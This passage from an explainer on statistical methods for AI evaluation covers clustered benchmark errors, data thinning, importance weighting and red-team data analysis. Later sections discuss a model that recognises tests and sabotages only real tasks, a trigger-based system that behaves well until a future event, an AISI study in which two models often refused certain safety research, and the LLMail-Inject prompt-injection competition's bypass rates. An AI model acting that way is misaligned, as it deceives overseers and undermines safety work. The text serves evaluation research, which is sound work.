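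Retraining a neural network hundreds of times usually takes too much computation, so Yuval and Rosset propose two shortcuts. One retrains only the last layer, and the other restarts training from the finished network and stops early. They tested the first on a network that detects smiles, trained on about 2,000 photographs of 100 celebrities and tested on 900 other people. Over 200 repetitions, the correction removed most of the bias. They tested the second on Airbnb listings from 100 small areas of New York, where the network predicted whether a property advertised hot water. It reduced the bias in the error rate, but removed less of the bias in cross-entropy, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. They expect both shortcuts to correct too little, because they limit how far the network can adapt to the artificial data.

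The experiments in both papers compare the correction with ordinary cross-validation, not with leaving out whole groups. With 100 celebrities, leaving out ten at a time would be easy and would not require a model of the correlation. The correction has a clearer advantage when groups cross, for example when each observation belongs to both a user and a day. To test on new users and new days, a developer must remove both the test users and the test days from the training data. With ten users, five days and equal amounts of data for each combination, holding out one user and one day leaves 72% of the data for training and 2% for testing, while the correction uses all the data.

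### How precise a grouped score is

A group split makes the test score independent of the training part, but the questions within the test part are still related. The ordinary standard error treats them as independent and is therefore usually too small. Miller recommends the grouped standard error from the social sciences:

(grouped SE)² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a system tends to do well on all of a passage's questions or badly on all of them, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

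When all groups have m questions and any two questions in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1).

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish. In the earlier example of 500 questions on 100 passages, with a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. The questions are therefore as informative as 250 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.3 points instead of 1.6. If the developer puts 50 passages in each part, the test score has a standard error of 3.2 points.

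Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors gives the number of independent questions that would produce an equally precise estimate.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Grouped SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
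| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but it estimates a model's average score less precisely, relative to how much scores vary between questions.

Large groups can matter even when the correlation within them is low. In public results from 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same repository. If the 12 repositories were equal in size, each would have about 42 tasks, and the design effect for performance on new repositories would be about 2.4.

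Miller compares two systems by applying the grouped formula to the difference between their scores on each question, which cancels out shared difficulty. Rankings may stay the same even when intervals widen. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals from 200 contexts. Resampling whole contexts instead of pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

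### Too few groups

The grouped standard error is estimated from the variation between groups, so it requires many groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 50. They note that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) illustrates both problems. It combines human labels with machine predictions for broadcast frames. Intervals that treated the frames as independent contained the true value in 25% to 54% of simulations, against a target of 95%. Intervals that accounted for groups did so in 93% to 95% of simulations in most settings, but in 88% when there were few labelled groups.

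Resampling whole groups, which software such as *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers for benchmark results, has the same weakness. When Qiu drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the full pool's score about half the time, and intervals from resampling templates contained it 85% of the time. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage.

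Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Neither ordinary nor grouped intervals based on the central limit theorem reached their intended coverage in small samples. A Bayesian hierarchical model did. It assumes that the system has an overall pass rate θ and that each passage t has its own pass rate θₜ, drawn from

Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

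These passage rates average θ and vary more when d is smaller. The correlation between results on two questions about the same passage is 1/(d + 1). The method starts with a prior distribution for θ and d, then gives more weight to the values that best fit the number of questions passed for each passage. The resulting interval for θ allows for uncertainty about how much passages differ.

The simulation favoured this method because the researchers generated the data from the same prior that the model used, although they report that it generally did no worse than the standard intervals under other conditions. The prior for d matters when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues use an exponential distribution with mean 1, which gives a 63% chance that the correlation is above 0.5. A correlation of 0.034, as in SWE-bench repositories, requires d to be about 28, which is practically impossible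 under this prior. An evaluator with a handful of repositories would need a different prior to avoid intervals that are far too wide.

### Finding groups without labels

All these methods require someone to know the groups. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer them from the text of the prompts. A language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. The researchers first calculated the Hopkins statistic for these embeddings, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clusters. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 across 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, including GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval.

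The Bayesian model treats the number of groups as unknown. For each possible number, an algorithm groups the most similar prompts, and the model assumes that all prompts in a group have the same pass rate. Groupings that better explain the results get more weight. The final score is the average of the groups' pass rates, so 50 versions of one attack count as much as a single version of another.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool, using two small language models and 25 runs per prompt. The grouped model predicted results on held-out prompts with 4% to 73% less error than methods without groups. Its estimates also suggest that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set of attacks, grouping changed the success rates for the two language models from 31% and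 21% to 26% and 24%.

The method's intervals cannot replace the grouped standard error. For the model with the 31% success rate, the ordinary interval ran from 22% to 40%, while the method's grouped interval ran from 24% to 28%, even though the method had found fewer independent prompts. The narrower interval is for the average over the groups in the benchmark. It does not account for chance in which groups were included, whereas the model from Bowyer and colleagues does.

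Similar text is also an imperfect sign of related results. Two similar questions may differ greatly in difficulty, and two that look different may depend on the same trick. A shared judge or a server failure can also make results related, and embeddings of the questions don't capture either.

A label can explain the results without being a reason to keep items together. Qiu sorted the problems in MATH-500 into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and drew samples that each contained all the problems from 12 combinations. Ordinary 95% intervals had only 58% coverage, and correcting for the groups raised it to 95%. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The evaluator needs to treat subject as a random group only if the mix of subjects could have been different.

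### Group splits and thinning

| | Group split | Thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | Several | One is enough if the analyst knows the covariance |
| Group boundaries | The analyst must know them | The covariance matrix takes their place |
| Distribution of the scores | Any | The analyst must know the family and often the variance |
| Groups in the test part | Only those left out of training | All of them |

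Some datasets are unsuitable for a group split. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) examines seven datasets for predicting students' results. Three had enough groups, and their scores fell by 0.06 to 0.13 when a group split replaced a random one, in one case from 0.614 to 0.484. Another had only two schools, so leaving one out tested whether a model could transfer from one particular school to the other. Another had no group labels.

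Thinning can fill this gap when reliable knowledge of the covariance comes from outside the dataset. More often, the analyst has to estimate the covariance from many independent groups with known boundaries, and can usually split those groups instead.

### A single group

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about one document, as in the earlier example. If the developer cares only about this document, a random split of the questions is appropriate. If the developer cares about documents in general, a group split is impossible because there is only one group, and a random split is almost useless because the two halves are far from independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between questions, the averages of two random halves have a correlation of 0.98.

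The grouped standard error also fails when all questions are in one group, and it makes the score look more precise than it is. The deviations from the average always add up to zero, so the formula gives the ordinary standard error divided by √n. For 100 questions with a 70% pass rate, that is 0.46 points instead of 4.6. Resampling groups doesn't help either, because it returns the same document every time. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from one repository, the resulting intervals never contained the full benchmark score.

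Corrected cross-validation and thinning can both handle one document in principle, but only if the developer knows how strongly its questions are correlated. A single set of scores cannot reveal this (the problem behind the impossibility theorem), so the developer has to bring the information from elsewhere, such as earlier results on many documents. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Correlation between questions | Standard error for new documents |
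|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 points |
| 0.1 | 15.1 points |
| 0.5 | 32.6 points |

If the developer thins the scores using a correlation of 0.1 when the true value is 0.5, the averages of the two parts will have a correlation of 0.64.

Qiu used results from ten earlier systems to estimate the correlation between tasks in the same repository, then used that estimate to widen the ordinary intervals for other systems. This worked well, raising coverage from 83% to about 95% with 40 tasks from one repository. But the earlier systems had attempted the same 500 tasks, so the result doesn't show that a correlation estimated on one benchmark will suit another.

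In a long log from one user, events far apart in time may be nearly independent, so a split that leaves a time gap between the training and test parts can test how well the system will serve that user later. It doesn't test how well the system will serve other users, because the same user's habits affect both parts.

Writing questions on more documents is more useful than writing more questions on the same one. With a correlation of 0.5, spreading the same 100 questions evenly over ten documents instead of one would reduce the standard error from 32.6 to 10.7 points. The developer could then put five documents in each part.

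## Distribution shift and observations that differ from one another

Independent data can fail to be identically distributed in two ways. The observations may differ from one another, as when a survey reaches thousands of people in one county and thirty in the next. Or the whole dataset may come from the wrong population, as when a benchmark contains few of the tasks that users give a system. Thinning works well for differences between observations but does not correct for a wrong population.

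### Observations with their own means and precision

Suppose the observations are independent and normal, each with its own mean μᵢ and known variance σᵢ². Each observation carries Fisher information 1/σᵢ² about its mean. Thinning puts ε/σᵢ² of that information in the training part and the rest in the test part, so every observation, however noisy, contributes the same fraction ε of its information to training.

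For example, two measurements of the same quantity might carry 9 units and 1 unit of information. Sample splitting leaves either 9 units or 1 unit for the test, while thinning with ε = 0.5 always leaves 5. Both methods leave 5 units on average, but the standard error averages 0.67 under sample splitting and is 0.45 under thinning.

A review by Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case where this matters. A regression tree uses yes/no questions about the inputs to divide observations into regions with similar outcomes. An evaluator might use one to find the kinds of task on which an agent does worst, then want a confidence interval for the agent's average score on them. Ordinary intervals computed from the same data that produced the tree are unreliable. When the simulated data had no real pattern to find, 90% intervals contained the region's true average in only 35.8% of datasets.

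The main simulation had 200 observations with 20 inputs, three of which determined the true averages in four regions. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each of three strengths of the pattern, fitted a four-region tree to each one, and computed a 90% interval for every region. They gave 50%, 75% or 90% of the information to the training part.

Sample splitting and thinning found the true regions about equally well, and both reached 90% coverage. But sample splitting sometimes produced infinitely wide intervals when a region contained no test observations. The smallest true region held about 8% of the observations. With 20 observations in the test part, the chance that none falls in such a region is 0.92^20, or about 19%. Thinning keeps every observation in both parts, so its intervals were always finite.

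Another method outperformed thinning in this simulation. It adds noise while building the tree and then computes the intervals from all the data, conditional on the resulting tree. For trees of equal quality, its intervals were narrower than those from thinning or sample splitting, and they became narrower still as the pattern grew stronger. However, each way of choosing regions requires deriving a new conditional distribution. Unlike sample splitting, both this method and thinning also need the noise variance, for which the researchers supplied the true value.

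### Survey estimates for 281 areas

Survey estimates also differ in precision, because some areas have fewer respondents than others. Kawano and colleagues tested thinning on such estimates, using 1.76 million individual records for California from the US government's American Community Survey. They treated the records as the whole population, so they knew the true employment rate in each of 281 areas. They then drew samples and calculated an estimate and a variance dᵢ for each area.

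The candidate models combined each area's own estimate with a prediction from a smooth map. The map used between 3 and 60 spatial patterns, with more patterns giving finer detail. On average across the samples, 15 patterns gave the most accurate estimates, and the study tested how close each selection method came to that number.

To score a model, they thinned every area's estimate using that area's variance, fitted the model to the training parts, and averaged

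(θ̂ᵢ − X₂ᵢ/(1 − ε))² − dᵢ/(1 − ε)

over the areas, where θ̂ᵢ is the model's estimate and X₂ᵢ the test part. The subtraction removes the noise in the test part, which is greater in areas with few respondents.

The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the number of patterns chosen, from 50 samples at each of three sampling rates. The thinning results use ε = 0.6 and the average of five repeats. DIC and WAIC are standard criteria that score a model on its fit to the data, with a penalty for complexity. Empirical simulation treats the survey estimates as the truth, adds noise to them, and checks how well a model recovers the originals.

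| Method | 0.75% sampled | 1.25% sampled | 1.75% sampled | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning, squared error | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Thinning, likelihood | 8.9 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Empirical simulation | 10.7 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| DIC | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| WAIC | 6.8 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 10.6 |

Thinning was the most consistent method but not always the most accurate. DIC and WAIC did better with the smallest samples, because thinning adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. Empirical simulation did better with the largest samples, because the survey estimates were close to the truth. The overall advantage of thinning over empirical simulation is small and comes from one state and one outcome.

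Thinning also tended to choose maps that were too smooth, because it tests models fitted to noisier data than the final model will use. Suppose a model combines an area's own estimate, with variance 1, and a map prediction whose errors also have variance 1. Its expected squared error rises by 25%, from 0.50 with the full data to 0.625 with a training part at ε = 0.6. If the map's errors have variance 0.25, the model relies less on the area's own estimate and its error rises by only 9%, from 0.20 to 0.217. Models with more patterns lose further accuracy because they must estimate more coefficients from the noisier data. This second loss was the larger one in this study, and with ε below 0.5 the method chose 7 to 12 too few patterns on average.

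Kawano and colleagues recommend ε between 0.5 and 0.7 and about five independent repeats. They found that repeating a two-part split worked better than dividing each estimate into five parts and testing on each in turn. With the same training fraction and amount of computation, the five-part version's variance was 23% to 69% higher.

### Noise that cancels across repeats

A larger training part makes the tested model more like the final one, but leaves a very noisy test part. Liu, Panigrahi and Soloff (2026), in *Cross-Validation with Antithetic Gaussian Randomization*, reduce this problem by choosing noise that cancels between repeats. They make K pairs from the outcomes Y:

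training part = Y + √α ωₖ and test part = Y − ωₖ/√α.

Each noise vector ωₖ has the same covariance as Y, so the two parts of a pair are independent. The training part contains 1/(1 + α) of the information, which is 99% when α = 0.01. In the earlier method of Oliveira and colleagues, the K noise vectors are independent of one another, and the variance of the estimated error grows in proportion to 1/α as α shrinks. Liu and colleagues instead make the vectors sum to zero, which gives any two of them a correlation of −1/(K − 1).

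With K = 2, the second noise vector is the first with its sign reversed. Suppose a single outcome is 2, its variance is 1, the model predicts half of whatever value it receives, and α = 0.01. If the first noise draw is 1, the training part is 2.1 and the test part is −8. The squared error, minus a correction of ω²/α for the added noise, is

(−8 − 1.05)² − 100 = −18.1.

With the noise reversed, the training part is 1.9 and the test part is 12, which gives (12 − 0.95)² − 100 = 22.1. Neither estimate is useful alone, but their average is 2.0, the same answer given by Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a classical formula for this model's error.

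Liu and colleagues first tried this on 100 noisy observations of an increasing step function, using a model that fits an increasing curve. Two repeats of their method estimated the model's error more accurately than leave-one-out cross-validation, which needed 100 fits. They also tested logistic regression on 100 observations with some rare categories, which an ordinary split may leave out of a training part. Their method was much more accurate than cross-validation with 10 or 20 folds, even though they had to estimate the covariance. It also did better for a small neural network trained on 1,000 observations.

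A fourth experiment involved tuning a program that removes noise from images. With α = 0.01, cancelling noise led to the best of 20 settings in 96 of 100 simulations, while independent noise did so in 64. With α = 0.2, both methods chose a worse setting every time, because the training images were too noisy to show which setting suited the original. Errors were independent between observations in all four experiments, so these results don't show how well the method copes with correlated errors.

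Chattopadhyay, Liu and Panigrahi (2026), in *On the optimality of antithetic randomization for cross-validation*, prove that this negative correlation is necessary as well as sufficient. When a model's predictions change smoothly with the data, no other correlation between the noise vectors keeps the variance from the added noise bounded as α approaches zero. If the predictions can jump, the variance may still grow, but no faster than 1/√α. The choice of a leaderboard winner can jump, since a tiny change in the scores can replace one system with another. A developer who uses cancelling noise there should therefore not make α extremely small.

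### Both parts come from the original population

Liu and colleagues estimate the error on an independent copy of the observed data. The copy comes from the same population as the data, so their method cannot estimate the error in a different population. Every form of thinning has this limitation.

Suppose agent tasks, in which a system uses tools over many steps, make up 10% of the records in an evaluation but will make up 50% of deployment. Two systems have the following pass rates.

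| | Agent tasks | Other requests | Evaluation (10% agent tasks) | Deployment (50% agent tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 90% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| System B | 70% | 84% | 82.6% | 77.0% |

If the developer thins A's average score, the training and test parts both have a mean of 86% on the original scale, whatever ε is. The added noise has mean zero, so it cannot move either mean towards 70%. A will usually score higher than B in both parts, although B is better in deployment by seven points. A random split of the records would have the same result.

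*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares the prompts in a model's training data with those that users later send. It finds that larger natural shifts correlate with worse performance after deployment, though the study relied on a language model to judge the replies. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that a model's most recent score and a time-series forecast both predicted its future performance better than the average of all its past scores did. Both were also better at identifying which model would do best later. An old evaluation can therefore mislead even if nobody trained on its items and the developer split them correctly.

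### Importance weighting

If the developer knows how the two populations differ, importance weighting can correct the score. Write p(x) for the share of evaluation records of type x, q(x) for their share in deployment, and μ(x) for the system's pass rate on that type. Each record of type x receives the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The average of w(x)μ(x) over the evaluation population is the sum of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × μ(x) over all types. The p(x) terms cancel, leaving the sum of q(x)μ(x), which is the pass rate in deployment.

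If 100 of 1,000 records are agent tasks, the developer can make them count for half the score by giving each one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and every other record a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. System A's score is then 70% on average, compared with 86% without weighting.

The price is lower precision, because half the score now depends on 100 records. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

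(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The weights sum to 1,000, and their squares sum to 100 × 25 + 900 × 0.309, or about 2,778. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778, or 360, so the weighted score is about as precise as a plain average of 360 records from deployment.

This rule of thumb ignores any difference in how noisy the two kinds of record are. For system A, results on agent tasks have a variance of 0.25 and other results a variance of 0.09. The standard error of the weighted score is √(0.5² × 0.25/100 + 0.5² × 0.09/900), or 2.5 points. It would be 2.4 points with 360 records from deployment and 1.4 points with 1,000. Evaluating the system on another 400 agent tasks would reduce the standard error of the weighted score to 1.2 points, so a developer who knows which kind of data is missing may do better to collect more of it.

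Weighting depends on three conditions:

- The system must have the same pass rate on a given type of record in both populations. Statisticians call such a change covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs changes.
- The populations must overlap, which means that every type of record in deployment must also occur in the evaluation. With only 10 agent tasks among the 1,000 records, each would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. With none, there would be nothing to weight.
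- The developer must know the weights or estimate them well. If agent tasks in fact make up 60% of deployment, system A's true pass rate is 66%, and the weights for 50% will overstate it by four points.

When prompts differ in many ways, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and its probabilities are accurate, each evaluation prompt's weight is the predicted odds that it came from deployment. If the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, they do not overlap and weighting is impossible.

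*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) develops deployment-weighted scores for language models, assuming covariate shift and overlap. It divides the weighted sum of the results by the sum of the weights, so the score remains an average even when the weights don't add up to the number of records. The variance formula squares the weights, so a few heavily weighted records can make a score very imprecise.

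### Combining weights with a split

Weighting changes which population a score describes, and splitting keeps the choice of system from biasing the score. A developer choosing between systems for a new population needs both, and should weight the training part as well as the test part. In the example, unweighted training data would favour system A. Weighting only the test part would then give a valid estimate of 70% for A, but the developer would have chosen the wrong system.

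With a group split, the developer first assigns whole groups to one part or the other, then weights the records within each part. The standard error must account for both the weights and the groups. If the 100 agent tasks came from ten users, half of the weighted score would depend on those ten people, or on five of them in each part after an even split. An effective sample size calculated from individual records would then be far too high.

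To thin a weighted average, the developer can adapt the recipe for benchmark averages by including the weight of each record in the noise:

Z = (1/N) Σ ζᵢ wᵢ (Yᵢ − Ȳ_c).

Here N is the number of records, the weights add up to N, and Ȳ_c contains the systems' averages for record i's type. ζᵢ is the random number from that recipe, and it is the same for all systems and all records in a group. Adding Z to the weighted average gives the training part, and subtracting it gives the test part. For system A, each part has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

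Large weights also make the normal approximation worse, because a few records can dominate the average. If ten agent tasks each had a weight of 50, half the score could depend on ten pass-or-fail results. Thinning would then be unreliable, and a split would leave about five of those ten tasks in each part.

### What the weights leave out

Weights correct only for the differences the developer measured. Suppose 80% of the agent tasks in the evaluation are short, and system A passes 60% of short tasks and 10% of long ones. Its pass rate on agent tasks is then 50%, as in the table. If only 20% of agent tasks in deployment are short, system A passes 20% of agent tasks there, and its overall pass rate is 55%. A developer who weights by the share of agent tasks but ignores their length will expect an overall pass rate of 70%.

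Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that established corrections for shift address only the observed differences between populations. Their framework turns an assumption about the strength of the omitted variables into a bound on a model's worst-case performance. In a simple version of this idea, if the developer believes only that the pass rate on agent tasks in deployment lies between 20% and 60%, the overall pass rate lies between 55% and 75%. This range is less satisfying than a single number, but it includes the main uncertainty, which the 2.5-point standard error leaves out.

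In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found that training with such bounds improved performance on new populations more than standard corrections did. The framework can also indicate how strong the omitted variables are if outcomes from the new population are available. Otherwise, the developer has to judge this from outside knowledge.

### Shifts caused by the developer's own decision

A developer can create a shift by acting on the results of an evaluation. Suppose a log contains 1,000 prompts, each sent to one of four models at random, and the developer designs a rule that sends each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. For most prompts, the log has no response from the model the rule chooses.

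Inverse probability weighting uses only the prompts for which the model chosen at random in the log matches the rule's choice. Each prompt had a one in four chance of matching, so each match receives a weight of 4. The estimate is right on average if the developer designed the rule on separate data, but it uses only about 250 prompts. If the rule chose among 100 configurations instead of four models, it would use only about ten.

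Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that evaluating the rule with a model's predictions of the missing outcomes can produce large imaginary gains. The model may be accurate on the historical data but have small systematic errors for unusual combinations of case and decision. A rule that chooses the highest predicted outcome will favour combinations whose predictions are too high, so those errors matter much more under the new rule than they did in the historical data.

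Sample splitting does not necessarily solve this problem. The developer can design the rule using a model trained on one half of the data and evaluate it using a separate model trained on the other half, but if both models share systematic errors, the evaluation will not detect them. Bastani and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can be arbitrarily large even with random assignment, sample splitting, and an accurate and stable model.

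They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to increase employment. They built the data so that no assignment rule could do better than chance, yet they estimated gains of around 60% when they used the standard method. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The real programmes may still produce gains. After seeing the critique, one of the teams behind those estimates produced new ones that do not rely on predicted outcomes, and these did establish gains. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade, 53 used the same faulty method.

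### When the system itself behaves differently

Weighting the inputs also fails when a system responds differently to the same input. A company may deploy a compressed version of the model it tested, or change the sampling temperature or the tools. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines this problem for conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. It combines three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures, calibrates the method under one of the 12 configurations, and measures how often the sets contain the right answer under another. Reweighting prompts from one configuration cannot reproduce the system's behavior under another, so the developer has to test the system that will be deployed.

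A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests, and sabotages 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and none of those it takes to be tests. Sabotage will then occur in 0.05% of test tasks, compared with 1% of tasks in deployment. Any split of the test transcripts will give two parts with the same misleading rate. Weighting would help only if the developer could identify the 5% of tests that the model mistook for real work.

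In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5) would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. The institute designed the simulation to resemble a coding agent's real working environment. It also studied how easily models recognise tests.

To separate clues in the environment from clues in the task, the researchers took tasks from their own use of a coding agent and ran them in the simulation. When asked, the models could not reliably tell these runs from the original ones. But they could still tell the alignment tests from ordinary deployment data, so the clues were in the tasks. AISI found no sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do certain safety research. A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently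 in it. However, if it can reliably tell test data from deployment data, the two may lack the overlap that weighting requires.

### Random checks of real outputs

Another approach is to make the training data match the cases on which the system will be used. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2020) proposed having people make forecasts for a random selection of the cases of interest, training a neural network to predict those forecasts, and then applying the network to the remaining cases. Because the selection is random, the training cases and the remaining cases come from the same distribution.

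A critic can object that training cases never fully match deployment cases, because the developer uses them for different purposes and a system might detect the difference. For example, a system could behave well until it learns that someone has factored a particular large number, which nobody had done at the time of its training. No training case would show what the system does after that.

On this view, the assurance comes from checking real outputs at random, not from identical training and deployment data. After the system produces its outputs, the developer picks some at random and compares them with trusted answers. The checked outputs represent all the outputs from that period, whatever data the developer used for training. A system that intends to misbehave also has less freedom, because it can't predict which outputs the developer will check.

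Checking a random sample of a system's outputs is arguably just ordinary validation. The checked and unchecked outputs are random samples from the same population, so the usual i.i.d. reasoning applies and no new principle is needed. Only these two sets of outputs have to come from the same population. Training on similar data helps the system perform well, but the measured performance can be trustworthy without it.

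A more serious reply is that random checks have some of the same weaknesses. A system that could predict which outputs would be checked could behave well only on those. If its behaviour changes over time, last month's checks don't cover this month's outputs. The developer also needs a trusted answer, which may be expensive or unavailable for hard problems. Defenders suggest that a person could examine the system's answer and justification instead of working out the answer themselves. This is often easier, but it assumes that an answer that convinces the person is correct.

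Random checks are also better for estimating average behaviour than for detecting rare disasters. If 300 checks find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without a failure. If a system causes a single disaster in 100,000 outputs, a developer who checks a random 1% of them has a 99% chance of missing it.

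The developer can check a larger share of outputs where failures would do the most harm, then use weights to correct the average. For example, if it checks 10% of agent tasks and 1% of other requests, each checked agent task gets a weight of 10 and each other checked request a weight of 100. The developer knows these weights exactly, unlike the weights that connect a benchmark to deployment, and overlap is guaranteed because every output has some chance of selection. If the developer then uses the failures to change the system, the checked outputs become training data, and the new version needs new checks.

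## Red-team transcripts and deployment logs

Red-team transcripts and deployment logs consist mostly of text, and text does not follow a known family of distributions. An analyst can therefore thin only summaries of it, such as the number of incidents in a week, the number of replies a judge labelled harmful, or an average score.

### What a thinned summary holds out

Suppose 40 transcripts in a month's log contain harmful replies. A developer reads all 40, writes a filter to catch similar cases, and then thins the count into 23 and 17. The two counts may be independent, but the developer has read the text behind both, so they cannot use the test count to check whether the filter works on text that did not influence its design.

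A developer can use thinned counts to test a decision that was based only on counts. With incident counts for 50 product features, for example, the developer can use the training parts to pick the worst feature and that feature's test part to estimate its incident rate.

Anyone who reads a transcript can usually tell whether its harmful or harmless label is wrong, and so can undo the random label flips used in pass/fail fission. Adding noise to a score has the same weakness. These methods protect the test part only if the developer makes the choice without seeing the text.

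If the analyst still has the transcripts, Poisson thinning is the same as a random split. A coin toss assigns each incident to one part, and its transcript can go with it. Nobody has to read the test transcripts in advance, but they are independent of the training transcripts only if the two sets have no common source, and in red-team data they usually have one.

### How red-team attempts depend on one another

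The turns of a conversation depend on one another because the model's reply to each message reflects the earlier ones too, so turns from one conversation belong in the same part. Dependence between conversations is harder to remove, as a large public competition shows.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. They made 461,640 attempts in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. These attempts used only 208,095 distinct prompts, so more than half repeated an earlier one. In the first phase, 292 teams made an average of about 1,270 attempts each.

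The organisers told teams how the defences worked, gave feedback after every attempt, and did not penalise failure. Teams often worked on one challenge until they solved it, then tried the same approach on others. Testers can also copy attacks from each other or from public sources.

This makes the share of successful attempts hard to interpret. A team that fails 500 times before it gets through lowers the success rate, even though it has shown that a persistent attacker can succeed. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that eventually succeeded, which counts each team once per challenge. On one of the harder tasks, 60% of the teams that tried got past a text classifier, 32% got past a language model acting as judge, and 17% got past all the defences combined.

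### Why a split after an adaptive search fails

Splitting results into training and test parts does not work if a tester has already used them to choose the next prompt. Suppose a tester runs each prompt ten times, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The tester refines any prompt that succeeds at least six times and drops the others. After the search, an analyst randomly assigns five of each prompt's runs to training and five to test.

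Suppose one prompt has three successes in the training part. With no other information, the analyst should expect 2.5 successes out of five in the test part. But the training data also include the tester's next prompt, which is a refinement of this one. The first prompt must therefore have succeeded at least six times in total, so at least three successes are in the test part. This raises the expected number to 3.4 out of five, or 69%.

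The prompts that the tester refined average a 66% success rate in both parts, although the true rate is 50%. The split would have been valid if nobody had acted on the results. But the tester used all ten runs to choose which prompts to refine, so the next prompt carries information about the test runs into the training part. Thinning the total number of successes would leak information in the same way.

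The evaluator has to split the runs before the tester starts searching. If the tester sees only five runs of each prompt, the other five will average 50% no matter which prompts the tester refines. The evaluator can withhold those runs until the search ends, or run the chosen prompts again afterwards. Either approach estimates how often these prompts succeed, but doesn't show what a different tester would find.

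### Splitting by tester, attack family or campaign

A finished collection of attacks can still test a defence, such as a classifier that detects malicious prompts. The evaluator has to decide what should be new in the test part. In the LLMail-Inject data, each record has a team identifier, a time, a phase and the challenge attempted. A language model also labelled many prompts by strategy, such as obfuscation or social engineering. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked 200 of its judgements and agreed with 198.

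Splitting by team puts all of a team's attempts in one part. This keeps a team's small variations on one prompt together and tests the defence on new attackers in the same competition. Attacks that several teams copied may still appear in both parts.

A split by attack family tests the defence on a kind of attack that was absent from its training data. However, one team may use several families, so its habits can appear in both the training and test parts. Families are also hard to define. When the researchers grouped the prompts by wording, one algorithm produced 500 clusters, while another produced 198 and left 92,615 prompts unclustered.

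A split by campaign puts an earlier round of attacks in the training set and a later round in the test set. The test set then includes the attackers' response to changes in the defences, which the other two splits leave out. Between phases, the LLMail-Inject organisers strengthened several defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. They later tested detectors on the attacks from each phase that had made the assistant try to send a message.

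| Detector | Phase 1 attacks detected | Phase 2 attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |

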